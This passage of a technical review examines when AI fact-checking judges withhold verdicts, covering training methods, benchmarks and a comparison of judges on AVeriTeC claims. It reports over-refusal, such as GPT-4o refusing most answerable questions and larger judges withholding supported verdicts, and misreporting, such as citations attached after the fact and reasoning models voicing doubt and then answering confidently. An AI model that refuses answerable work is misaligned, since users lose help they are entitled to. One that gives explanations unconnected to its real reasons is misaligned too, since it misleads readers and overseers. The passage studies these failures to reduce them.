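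A developer can also raise the proportion by making the system abstain more often. A system that answered "supported" once, on its easiest claim, could score 100 per cent. Dey and Collomosse therefore report accuracy as well, but their accuracy measure treats "refuted" and "not enough information" as the same answer. A system could abstain on every claim that the evidence refutes without lowering its accuracy, so these results are little help in measuring over-abstention on those claims.

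### Repairs that avoid a needless abstention

When the judge contradicts itself, the program could take the label from the passage assessments instead of abstaining. For the Labor Day claim, the only assessed stance is "refuted", so the system would publish that label. This fix would have given the right label in all five cases in the main experiment.

This repair worked less well with other models. Across the ten judges, the checks rejected 27 verdicts because every passage that the judge had assessed with confidence pointed to the opposite label. That opposite label was right in all 14 cases from the three Qwen models, but in only five of the 13 from other families. Developers should test the repair on the judge they use before adopting it, because with some models it would publish more wrong verdicts than right ones.

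The program could also ask the judge again, but repeating the same request is unlikely to help. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran all 293 requests a second time, 20 verdicts changed. Of these, seven went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A better second request would point out the contradiction and ask the judge to resolve it. Nobody tested this in the audit, and the judge might change its passage assessments to fit the wrong verdict. The program could guard against that by keeping the original assessments and requiring a quotation for any change. If the contradiction remains, the system should report an internal error.

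If two passages support a claim only together, the program can test their combined text against the whole claim. This would fix the two abstentions caused by partial support, provided the passages describe the same event. If they describe different events, combining them would bring back patchwork aggregation.

Dey and Collomosse also tested a program that can move a verdict in either direction. It runs the entailment model on every three-sentence stretch of the retrieved documents, then withdraws "supported" if the evidence for it is weak or the contradiction strong. It restores "supported" to some rejected claims if the evidence is strong and the contradiction weak. Compared with SIFT alone, the program raised accuracy in nine of 12 combinations, although only three of the gains were statistically significant. In ten combinations, it also raised the proportion of "supported" verdicts that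 passed the entailment model's check. Some of this gain is circular, because the same model helped to choose the verdicts and then graded them. When a separately trained model graded them, the changes were mostly smaller but usually in the same direction.

### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

A reference can fully support a verdict without having influenced it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) examines models that write an answer first and then attach whatever passage looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this sense. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than their base model.

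The judge's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. In the Labor Day case, the reasoning contradicted the verdict, so it can't fully explain why the judge reached that verdict. When the two agree, a reader can't tell whether the reasoning led to the verdict or the model wrote it to fit. Some systems are designed to write the reasoning afterward, like the CheckThat! entry that receives a verdict and writes an article to support it.

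Only an experiment on the model, such as deleting or changing the cited sentences, can show what a verdict depended on. For example, a developer could change the council's count from 8 to 20 per cent and run the bus claim again. If the verdict stayed "refuted", the council's figure was probably not the reason for it. These tests require extra model calls, so they are more practical for auditing a system than for checking every verdict.

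For a reader with a single verdict, citation support matters more than faithfulness. If the cited passage establishes the claim, the verdict is as reliable as the source, however the model reached it. Faithfulness is more useful to a developer who wants to predict whether the next verdict will be right, because a model that answers from memory will tend to be wrong when the facts have changed.

A model that has already settled on "supported" may cite the operator's press release and leave out the council's count, so readers don't see the evidence against the verdict. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3 per cent of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9 per cent and DeepSeek 34.1 per cent. Most of the uncited pages may have been irrelevant or repetitive, but readers can't tell whether any of them contradicted the answer. Requiring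 only a supporting passage doesn't solve this problem. Developers can also require the system to cite the strongest passage against its verdict, or to state that it found none.

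## Training models to withhold a verdict

Training changes the judge itself so that it proposes fewer verdicts on thin evidence, whereas citation checks and thresholds act on verdicts it has already proposed. Developers can train the model on examples of abstention, on pairs of better and worse replies, or on scores for its own answers. Researchers have tested the best-known methods on question answering, where a model writes a short answer such as a name or a date. A judge that picks one of three or four labels is more likely to guess correctly, so some of the methods would teach it different behavior.

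### Examples that end in "I don't know"

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make target replies to a set of prompts more probable. If every target is an answer, the model learns to always answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without retrieved documents. Its wrong answers rose from 44.5 to 71.1 per cent, and its right answers fell from 40.1 to 28.9 per cent. The researchers suspect that training a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

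R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early remedy. It looks for training questions that the model can't answer and teaches the model to express uncertainty on those. Wei and colleagues built their own version for comparison:

1. The model answers each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the 256 replies is right, the program replaces the reference answer with "I don't know".
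3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the altered set.

With retrieved documents, this version cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5 to 33.1 per cent, while right answers fell only from 48.8 to 48.4 per cent.

The weak point is the second step. A model that gets a question right only once in 100 tries still has a 92 per cent chance of at least one correct reply in 256, so the program will usually keep the answer as the target. A program that sampled only one reply would make the opposite mistake. If the model normally gets a question right in seven tries out of ten, the program would still mark it as unknown 30 per cent of the time, and the tuning would then teach the model to withhold answers it usually gets right.

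The 256-reply test would fail for a judge of claims. A judge that guesses between "supported" and "refuted" is practically certain to pick the right label at least once in 256 replies, so no decisive claim would ever count as unknown. The label has to come from the evidence packet instead, so someone has to decide whether each packet is sufficient.

### Pairs of better and worse replies

Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) presents Trust-Align, which applies this method to answers from retrieved documents. It aims to train a model to cite documents for what it writes and to decline when they don't contain an answer. If the packet for the bus claim held only the operator's press release, the better reply would be that nothing in it covers all routes, and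 the worse one would be "supported", citing the press release.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and increases ln(*b*/*b*₀) − ln(*w*/*w*₀). Here *b* and *w* are the current model's probabilities for the better and worse replies, and *b*₀ and *w*₀ are the frozen copy's. Pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin have little further effect, so training concentrates on the pairs it still gets wrong.

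In one comparison, the documents lacked an answer to about 70 per cent of the questions. The untrained models' instructions allowed them to decline.

| Model | Declined when the documents lacked the answer | Answered when they contained it | Citation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.3% | 99.0% | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.7% | 97.3% | 32.8 |
| Small model, supervised tuning | 87.7% | 52.5% | 48.0 |
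| Small model, Trust-Align | 89.1% | 49.8% | 58.8 |

Compared with supervised tuning, training on preference pairs mainly improved the citations and hardly changed when the model declined to answer. Both trained models withheld about half of the answers that the documents contained. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the questions the documents can answer. Per 100 questions in this test, the Trust-Align model gave about 37 fewer unsupported answers than GPT-4 and withheld about 14 more supported ones. If the same rates held on AVeriTeC, where only 6.2 per cent of claims lack evidence, it would give about three fewer unsupported verdicts than GPT-4 per 100 claims and withhold about 46 more supported ones.

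### Scoring three outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a program scores them. Grading that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer rewards guessing, and a training reward built the same way trains the model to guess. TruthRL instead gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above 0.5. A reward of *a* for abstaining raises the threshold to (1 + *a*)/2. A developer who wants verdicts only when *p* is above 0.8 could set *a* to 0.6, or leave it at zero and raise the penalty for an error to 4.

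The model is never given these probabilities. Wei and colleagues use a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model answers each question several times. The program scores each reply by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes replies with positive scores more probable and replies with negative scores less probable. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and two abstentions, which earn 0. The average reward is −0.5, so each abstention scores +1 and each wrong answer scores −1. If abstentions also earned −1, all four replies would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

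Wei and colleagues' formula penalises abstention only when right answers in a group outnumber wrong ones, which is the threshold of 0.5 again. They describe abstention as penalised in any group that also contains a right answer, but in a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the abstention scores above average.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents:

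| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning (their version) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-outcome reward, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 20.1 points and right answers by only 3.7 points. Withholding answers at random would have removed more right answers than wrong ones.

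The model also abstained more often when the reward for abstention was higher, as expected. At a reward of −0.5, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above 0.25, and the model abstained on 15.4 per cent of questions. At +0.5, that threshold rises to 0.75, and the model abstained on 33.7 per cent. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also gives abstention a value of zero. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained at +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained at zero scores 49.2. Developers should therefore set the reward to match the value they place on abstaining.

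The TruthRL version of Llama kept to the threshold less closely on questions unlike those in training. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents, it abstained on 69 per cent of questions. Only 48.5 per cent of the answers it gave were right, so it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training a model to abstain builds a fixed confidence threshold for answering into the model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to state its confidence accurately, so the developer can choose the threshold later. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0.

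If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p* gives an expected reward of

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its confidence honestly. For an answer with *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. With honest confidence the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model should also give its most probable answer.

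Other ways to score confidence can fail here, such as the logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty but has no upper limit on its penalty. When this score is added to the reward for correctness, an honest answer with *p* = 0.3 has an expected reward of about −0.31. The model would do better to give a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

The RLCR reward does not make the model abstain. An honest guess with *p* = 0.1 still earns 0.01 on average, so the best policy is to answer everything and attach low confidence to the doubtful answers. The program then has to withhold those answers. A developer could also give a fixed reward for abstaining. Since an honest answer earns *p*² on average, a reward of 0.64 would make abstention worthwhile below *p* = 0.8.

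Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, then added irrelevant paragraphs so that every example had eight. This mix resembles what a search engine gives a judge. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with a separate classifier that estimates confidence afterwards. "New sets" is the average across six datasets that the model was not trained on.

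| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | New sets: right | New sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, then a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone was wrong on 37 per cent of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which suggests that it claimed near-certainty almost every time. RLCR corrected this with little loss of accuracy, but its confidence was only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.69). Its Brier score was 0.21, while a model that stated 0.62 confidence in every answer would score about 0.24. On the new datasets, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so a developer would need to recalibrate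 it before setting a threshold.

Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that written reasoning reached 0.09, using fewer than half as many tokens. On mathematics, RLCR matched the separate classifier's calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better. A developer who can run a second model therefore has a reasonable alternative to retraining the judge.

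The reward also depends on whether the answer matches the reference, even when the program has removed the paragraphs that would establish it. A correct guess or a remembered fact therefore earns the full reward for correctness. That suits a general assistant, but it would teach a judge to give verdicts that its packet doesn't support.

### How abstention training goes wrong

**Abstaining on everything hard** is the most visible failure. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG's factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 83.0 per cent. The R-Tuning version solved 2.4 per cent and abstained on 91.3 per cent, including most of the problems the untrained model could solve. The TruthRL version solved 84.6 per cent and abstained on 2.7 per cent.

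The same R-Tuning recipe had the opposite problem on MuSiQue, where the model abstained too rarely. With retrieved documents, the Llama version abstained on 17 per cent of questions and got 68 per cent wrong. Training on CRAG evidently did not teach it to recognise in general when it lacks an answer. A developer who tests a newly trained judge only on its training topics would miss both failures.

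**Learning the wording** is a subtler risk. If most unanswerable training examples share a style or source, the model can learn to recognise that style. The classifier that Qiu and colleagues trained on empty evidence markers made this kind of mistake. The best protection is to build examples in pairs that differ only in what makes one of them unanswerable. For the bus claim, one packet would include the council's count, and the other would replace it with a council page about the lanes' opening hours. Both packets then look relevant, and the model can't use the claim's wording to tell which example is unanswerable.

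**Labels can become outdated** as the model changes during training. Wei and colleagues tried giving abstentions +1 on questions that the 256-reply test had marked as unknown. On CRAG, right answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to labels that were set before training, because the model later became able to answer some of those questions. Fact-checking labels also become outdated as new evidence appears, so tuning a judge on FEVER's "not enough information" labels while showing it newer evidence could teach it to abstain on claims that the evidence now settles.

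### Which training examples matter

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples behind a model's abstentions. They began with 300 questions that a model should decline, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, each with an abstaining reply. For each training example, they then estimated how much more probable those replies would become if the example counted slightly more in training. This estimate, called an influence score, compares how the example changes the model's weights with the change that would make the abstaining replies more probable.

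They ranked 64,000 examples and took the 1,600 at either end, which they call "helpful" and "harmful". A typical harmful example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and its target reply bluffs about both. The researchers then retrained four models from the start, with the examples in the same order each time, after one of these changes:

- deleting the selected examples;
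- counting them twice;
- keeping each prompt but replacing its reply with a general statement that the model can't answer;
- keeping each prompt but replacing its reply with a willing one.

Deleting harmful examples or doubling helpful ones did not consistently increase abstention and sometimes reduced it, so the scores were not a reliable guide to editing data. Rewriting the replies as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, with abstention precision in brackets. The last three columns show results after the researchers rewrote 1,600 replies.

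| Model | Unchanged | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% (66.3) | 38.5% (66.3) | 43.0% (63.1) | 49.0% (61.7) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% (74.6) | 47.6% (67.2) | 56.1% (69.4) | 63.2% (63.8) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% (72.5) | 47.5% (72.3) | 62.8% (66.0) | 49.3% (71.7) |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% (77.0) | 50.2% (72.7) | 59.7% (70.7) | 63.3% (67.7) |

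Changing 2.5 per cent of the data raised abstention by up to 21 points, so a fairly small number of bluffing replies may greatly reduce abstention. However, precision fell, meaning that a larger share of the abstentions were on questions the model should have answered. This may be partly because the method replaced every selected reply with a refusal, even when the question had an answer. A developer would do better to check each selected example and write an appropriate reply.

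Luo and colleagues scored examples one by one but always changed at least 800 together, so the study doesn't trace an abstention to any single example. The effect was large for questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, which together made up most of the 300. For questions that leave out necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often did less than rewriting random ones. The researchers count this narrowness as a strength, because the model did not simply refuse more of everything. It also means that developers can't use examples of one kind of unanswerable question in place of another.

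### Whether one mechanism controls every kind of abstention

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that a question is unanswerable, or because it notices and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five models that reason at length before answering. They gave the models mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and told them they could reply "I don't know". The models abstained on 17 to 54 per cent of these problems. In many of the failures, the model answered "I don't know" when the researchers interrupted its reasoning to ask for an answer, and it could often explain what was missing.

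Asking a model why a problem is unsolvable suggests the answer, so probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, give better evidence of whether it can recognise this itself. By the end of the reasoning, they distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80 per cent accuracy for most models. Liu and colleagues then monitored this signal during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the signal was strong. Without any retraining, one 8-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 17 per cent of unsolvable problems to 61 per cent, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only one percentage point. At least for this kind of problem, the model needs more help abstaining when a fact is missing than recognising that it is missing. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that training for reasoning can weaken abstention.

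Itai and colleagues examined whether ambiguity, missing knowledge and policy refusal share an internal signal. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in whether the model has a reason to abstain. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one, and for policy refusal, they replaced a harmless task with a harmful one. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over 64 questions of each type and subtracted the average for the answerable versions. The result is an "abstention direction", a list of numbers that the researchers can add to or subtract from the activations while the model answers.

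In Qwen3-4B, adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Adding it also made the model abstain on answerable questions. The direction therefore controls how readily the model abstains, but doesn't make it better at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The three directions overlap slightly. On a similarity scale where 0 is unrelated and 1 is identical, missing knowledge and policy refusal scored 0.19, ambiguity and missing knowledge 0.16, and ambiguity and policy refusal 0.09. Random directions scored within about 0.02 of zero. Changing the ambiguity direction affected missing-knowledge questions but not policy refusals, while changing either of the other two affected all three kinds.

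Because of this overlap, training a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it invent more facts, and developers should test for that. When the researchers subtracted the policy-refusal direction, the model named an actress for a film character who doesn't exist, though it had said it was unsure before the change. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and from test questions built like the ones that produced the directions. It also doesn't cover the case that matters most to a verdict system, a clear question whose evidence packet is insufficient.

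Itai and colleagues found that directions computed from unrelated collections of answerable and unanswerable questions had weaker effects than those computed from pairs. They had expected this, because unrelated collections also differ in topic and style, and the average includes those differences. A training set assembled from separate sources would have the same flaw.

### Training a judge of claims

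Some judges need training to abstain less. DebateCV is a fact-checking system in which two language models argue opposite sides of a claim and a third, the moderator, gives the verdict. Before fine-tuning, the moderator tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive. A reward that only penalized wrong verdicts more heavily would have made this problem worse.

The TruthRL reward needs changing before anyone uses it on claims. If every claim in the training set is either true or false, the likelier verdict never has a negative expected reward, so training gives the model no incentive to abstain. Wei and colleagues report results for a similar case, questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger. On these questions, TruthRL raised correct answers from 49.5 to 68.9 per cent but abstentions only from 10.7 to 14.6 per cent. The percentages fit a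 set of 103 questions, which would mean four more abstentions.

Adding claims whose correct label is "not enough information" restores the incentive to abstain. Suppose abstaining earns 1 on those claims and 0 on the rest, while a decisive verdict still earns +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. If the judge gives "supported" a probability *s* and "not enough information" a probability *n*, the expected reward is 2*s* − 1 for answering "supported" and *n* for abstaining. When *s* is 0.6, answering "supported" has an expected reward of 0.2, so abstaining is better if *n* is 0.3 but worse if *n* is 0.1 because the remaining doubt is mostly that the claim may be false.

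With such a reward, a judge can still score points by giving verdicts from memory. To prevent that, the developer can make the correct label depend on the packet. The bus claim would appear in training twice, once with the council's count and the label "refuted", and once without the count and with the label "not enough information". A judge that answered "refuted" both times would lose a point on the second packet, even though it was right about the buses.

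## How often systems withhold too much or too little

A developer who uses a general-purpose model as a judge without training it to abstain needs to know how often it will give verdicts on too little evidence and how often it will withhold verdicts it could have given. Published rates vary widely. In one controlled test, GPT-4o refused most of the questions it should have answered, while the news assistants that the EBU and BBC examined declined only about one question in 180. Differences in instructions, evidence and scoring account for much of the gap.

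### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others have an answer that changed after the model's training, or leave out information needed to answer them. For example, one question asks for a dog's prednisone dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Questions with missing information are the most similar to a claim with an incomplete evidence packet.

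A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched people's on 88 per cent of the replies that both had labelled. The definition of abstention was broad, and included replies that expressed doubt or answered only part of the question as well as those that said "I don't know".

No model abstained reliably. Abstention was close to perfect on one set of questions with no known answer but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion.

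Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, including in mathematics and science, which such training targets. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, as Liu and colleagues also found with unsolvable mathematics problems. When one of the two models had more room to reason, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

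The likely cause is a reward given only for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that used such a reward. But the average covers only two models, so it is a rough guide to reasoning models in general, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised the abstention rate for both kinds of model without much loss of precision, so part of the weakness is easy to correct.

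### Defects planted in the evidence

Every question in the next test comes with passages to read, which makes it more like a verdict system's task. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a Wikipedia passage and 100 that came with several web documents. Language models then altered the question or the text to introduce one of six defects:

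| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whom the text does not name |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's Mars division, which does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two people's salaries |
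| No factual answer | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives their dimensions |

Each defect appears at three intensities. At low intensity, a competent reader can work around the flaw, so the model should answer. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse. High-intensity flaws are severe and often involve a logical paradox. The low-intensity cases therefore measure over-abstention, and the others measure under-abstention. There are 1,600 cases with one document and 1,506 with several.

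Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0 per cent, but scored 36.1 per cent with several documents. The best score with several documents was 47.4 per cent, by DeepSeek-R1.

In these figures, a refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right defect. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 47.4 per cent, may therefore have refused some of the other defective questions too, but named the wrong defect. On single documents, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 per cent of the time when it should have, but it named the right defect only 54.1 per cent of the time. It also refused over 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered. A verdict system that behaved like this would rarely publish an unsupported verdict, but it would also withhold most of the verdicts it should give.

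The models also overused missing information as an explanation. They gave it in a quarter of their replies on single documents, although it was the right reason in at most a sixth of cases. When they chose it wrongly, the right reason was most often ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A verdict system whose only form of abstention is "not enough information" would hide these mistakes.

Four language models wrote and approved the test cases, and both winners were among them, which may have helped their scores. In a sample checked by a human expert, 93.1 per cent of single-document cases and 88.3 per cent of multi-document cases were accepted, so roughly one multi-document case in nine may be faulty, which isn't enough to explain the low scores.

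### Results from 2026

The models in both tests are old, but later ones have not clearly improved. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 depended on pages that players wrote later, so a model could have learned those answers only if its training data included the pages, and the researchers checked for signs of that.

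The averages below cover 40 combinations of model and thinking mode:

| Set-up | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model wants them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped the models both answer and abstain. Further searches barely improved accuracy and made abstention less common, which fits what Pavlíček and colleagues found when they enlarged their collections. When asked about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search, but then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes, and based its answer on that.

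Thakur and colleagues don't count a model's denial that something exists as an abstention. One of their questions was how many armour points a horse gets from copper horse armour, an item added to the wiki in July 2025. The answer is four, but Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so the armour would give zero. Newer model families such as Qwen3.5 often made this mistake. The equivalent in a verdict system is treating an empty search as a refutation.

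Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly related to how often it abstained, though larger models answered more accurately. The result for release date changes if denials count as abstentions, so it depends partly on whether a developer considers denials acceptable. The prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain newer items, and a prompt with that warning might prevent some denials.

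After Trust-Align training on preference pairs, one small model abstained on 89.3 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of answerable ones. Other models had already reached a similar balance between abstaining and answering without special training.

### The same packet for every judge

Only a test on real claims can show how much these habits harm a verdict system's performance. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses 300 claims from AVeriTeC: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. For each claim, every judge read the same packet, which usually had eight passages. The packet mixed questions and answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written for that claim with others written for different claims. The judges could not search for more evidence.

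The researchers compared four open models as judges. The models came from three families, and two were Qwen models of different sizes. The researchers also tried two ways to improve the smallest model's verdicts. In one, a vote of five, the model judges the claim five times with the passages in a different order each time. The most common verdict wins, and a tie becomes "not enough information".

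The other procedure, which they call a Tribunal, splits the work into roles:

1. An advocate and a challenger, both language models, propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the packet.
3. An auditor, also a language model, decides what each quotation establishes without knowing which way the proposer meant it.
4. The program admits a quotation if the auditor and the proposer agree and no further rule blocks it.
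5. A fixed rule turns the admitted quotations into a verdict. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The counts below follow from the study's totals, which treat "conflicting evidence" as a decisive verdict. The last column includes a few failed runs.

| Procedure | Right decisive verdicts | Wrong decisive verdicts | No decisive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 153 | 50 | 97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 118 | 28 | 154 |
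| Gemma 4 31B | 121 | 38 | 141 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 57 | 22 | 221 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 163 | 49 | 88 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 130 | 36 | 134 |

When the judges gave a decisive verdict, they were right between 72 and 81 per cent of the time. They differed far more in how often they gave one, with each judge leaving between 88 and 221 claims undecided.

Whether the 9B or the 27B judge is better depends on the penalty for an error, which the study doesn't set. If a correct verdict gains 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong verdict loses *L* points, the 9B judge scores 153 − 50*L* and the 27B judge scores 118 − 28*L*. The more cautious 27B judge is better only if a wrong verdict loses more than about 1.6 points.

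At *L* = 1, the 9B judge leads the 27B judge by 103 points to 90. A confidence threshold of 0.8 corresponds to *L* = 4, where the 9B judge scores −47 and the 27B judge scores 6. A developer with that threshold would do better to abstain on everything than to use the 9B judge's verdicts as they stand. Giving a point for each correct "not enough information" verdict would lower the penalty at which the two judges tie to about 1.4, because the 27B judge got five more of those right.

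The vote of five beats the single 9B judge whatever the penalty for an error, with ten more right verdicts and one fewer wrong. That gain is small, given that reordering the passages was enough to switch the verdicts on 8 per cent of claims between right and wrong. The vote also beats the 27B judge until the penalty for an error reaches about 2.1 times the credit for a right verdict. All these break-even points are approximate because there were only 300 claims.

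### Why the larger judge abstained more

The 27B judge answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of these claims was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage in the packet described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge still answered "supported", as the annotators had. The 27B judge and the Gemma judge abstained because nothing connected the names to the event.

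The judges' instructions require evidence for the whole claim, so the larger models followed their instructions more literally than the annotators followed their own standard. A newspaper about to print two names might prefer the stricter reading, but the study counts it as an error because the reference label is "supported".

The researchers also developed the instructions with the 9B model, so instructions written for the larger model might close the gap. They ran compressed copies of all the models and turned off extended reasoning. The result is a good reason to test a larger judge before installing it, but it doesn't establish that larger models abstain more in general, and Joren and colleagues found roughly the opposite in question answering.

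The Tribunal had a different problem, abstaining on 132 claims, including 63 that the 9B judge alone had answered correctly. The program's own rules caused some of these losses. For the claim that tourism forms 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent. Three of the judges answered "refuted", and in one version of the Tribunal the auditor agreed, but the program rejected the finding because the claim did not specify a period. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on this claim.

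The six versions used different models in the roles and were right on 153 to 164 claims. The choice of auditor made the most difference. With the same 9B proposers, a 9B auditor admitted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor admitted 68, so the larger model withheld more in this role too.

The Tribunal was more useful when combined with the 9B judge, whose verdict stood unless the Tribunal reached one of its own. This combination was right on 195 claims, compared with 186 for the judge alone and 196 for the vote, and used about as much computing as the vote. It also replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones. The Tribunal records quotations that a person can check, but nobody has yet assessed whether those quotations justify the verdicts.

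### The same claims without the evidence

The researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Two judges and two versions of the Tribunal still gave decisive verdicts on 7 to 14 per cent of the 300 claims. The 9B judge did so on 43 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal did so on 38 with a 9B auditor and on 25 with a 27B auditor.

Between 63 and 81 per cent of these verdicts matched the reference label. The models may have recalled the facts from training, or some of the leftover passages may have been relevant by chance, so not every verdict was a blind guess. But some were absurd, such as the verdict on a claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A leftover passage about an unrelated story described a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this passage as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed that the claim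 came from a prank website, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". Every quotation check passed because the quoted words were in the packet.

The 27B judge gave 22 fewer verdicts than the 9B judge when the evidence was missing, but also 35 fewer correct verdicts when it was present. The larger model was less likely to give a verdict in both conditions, and the researchers conclude that the models differed in how readily they decide, not in how well they recognise missing evidence.

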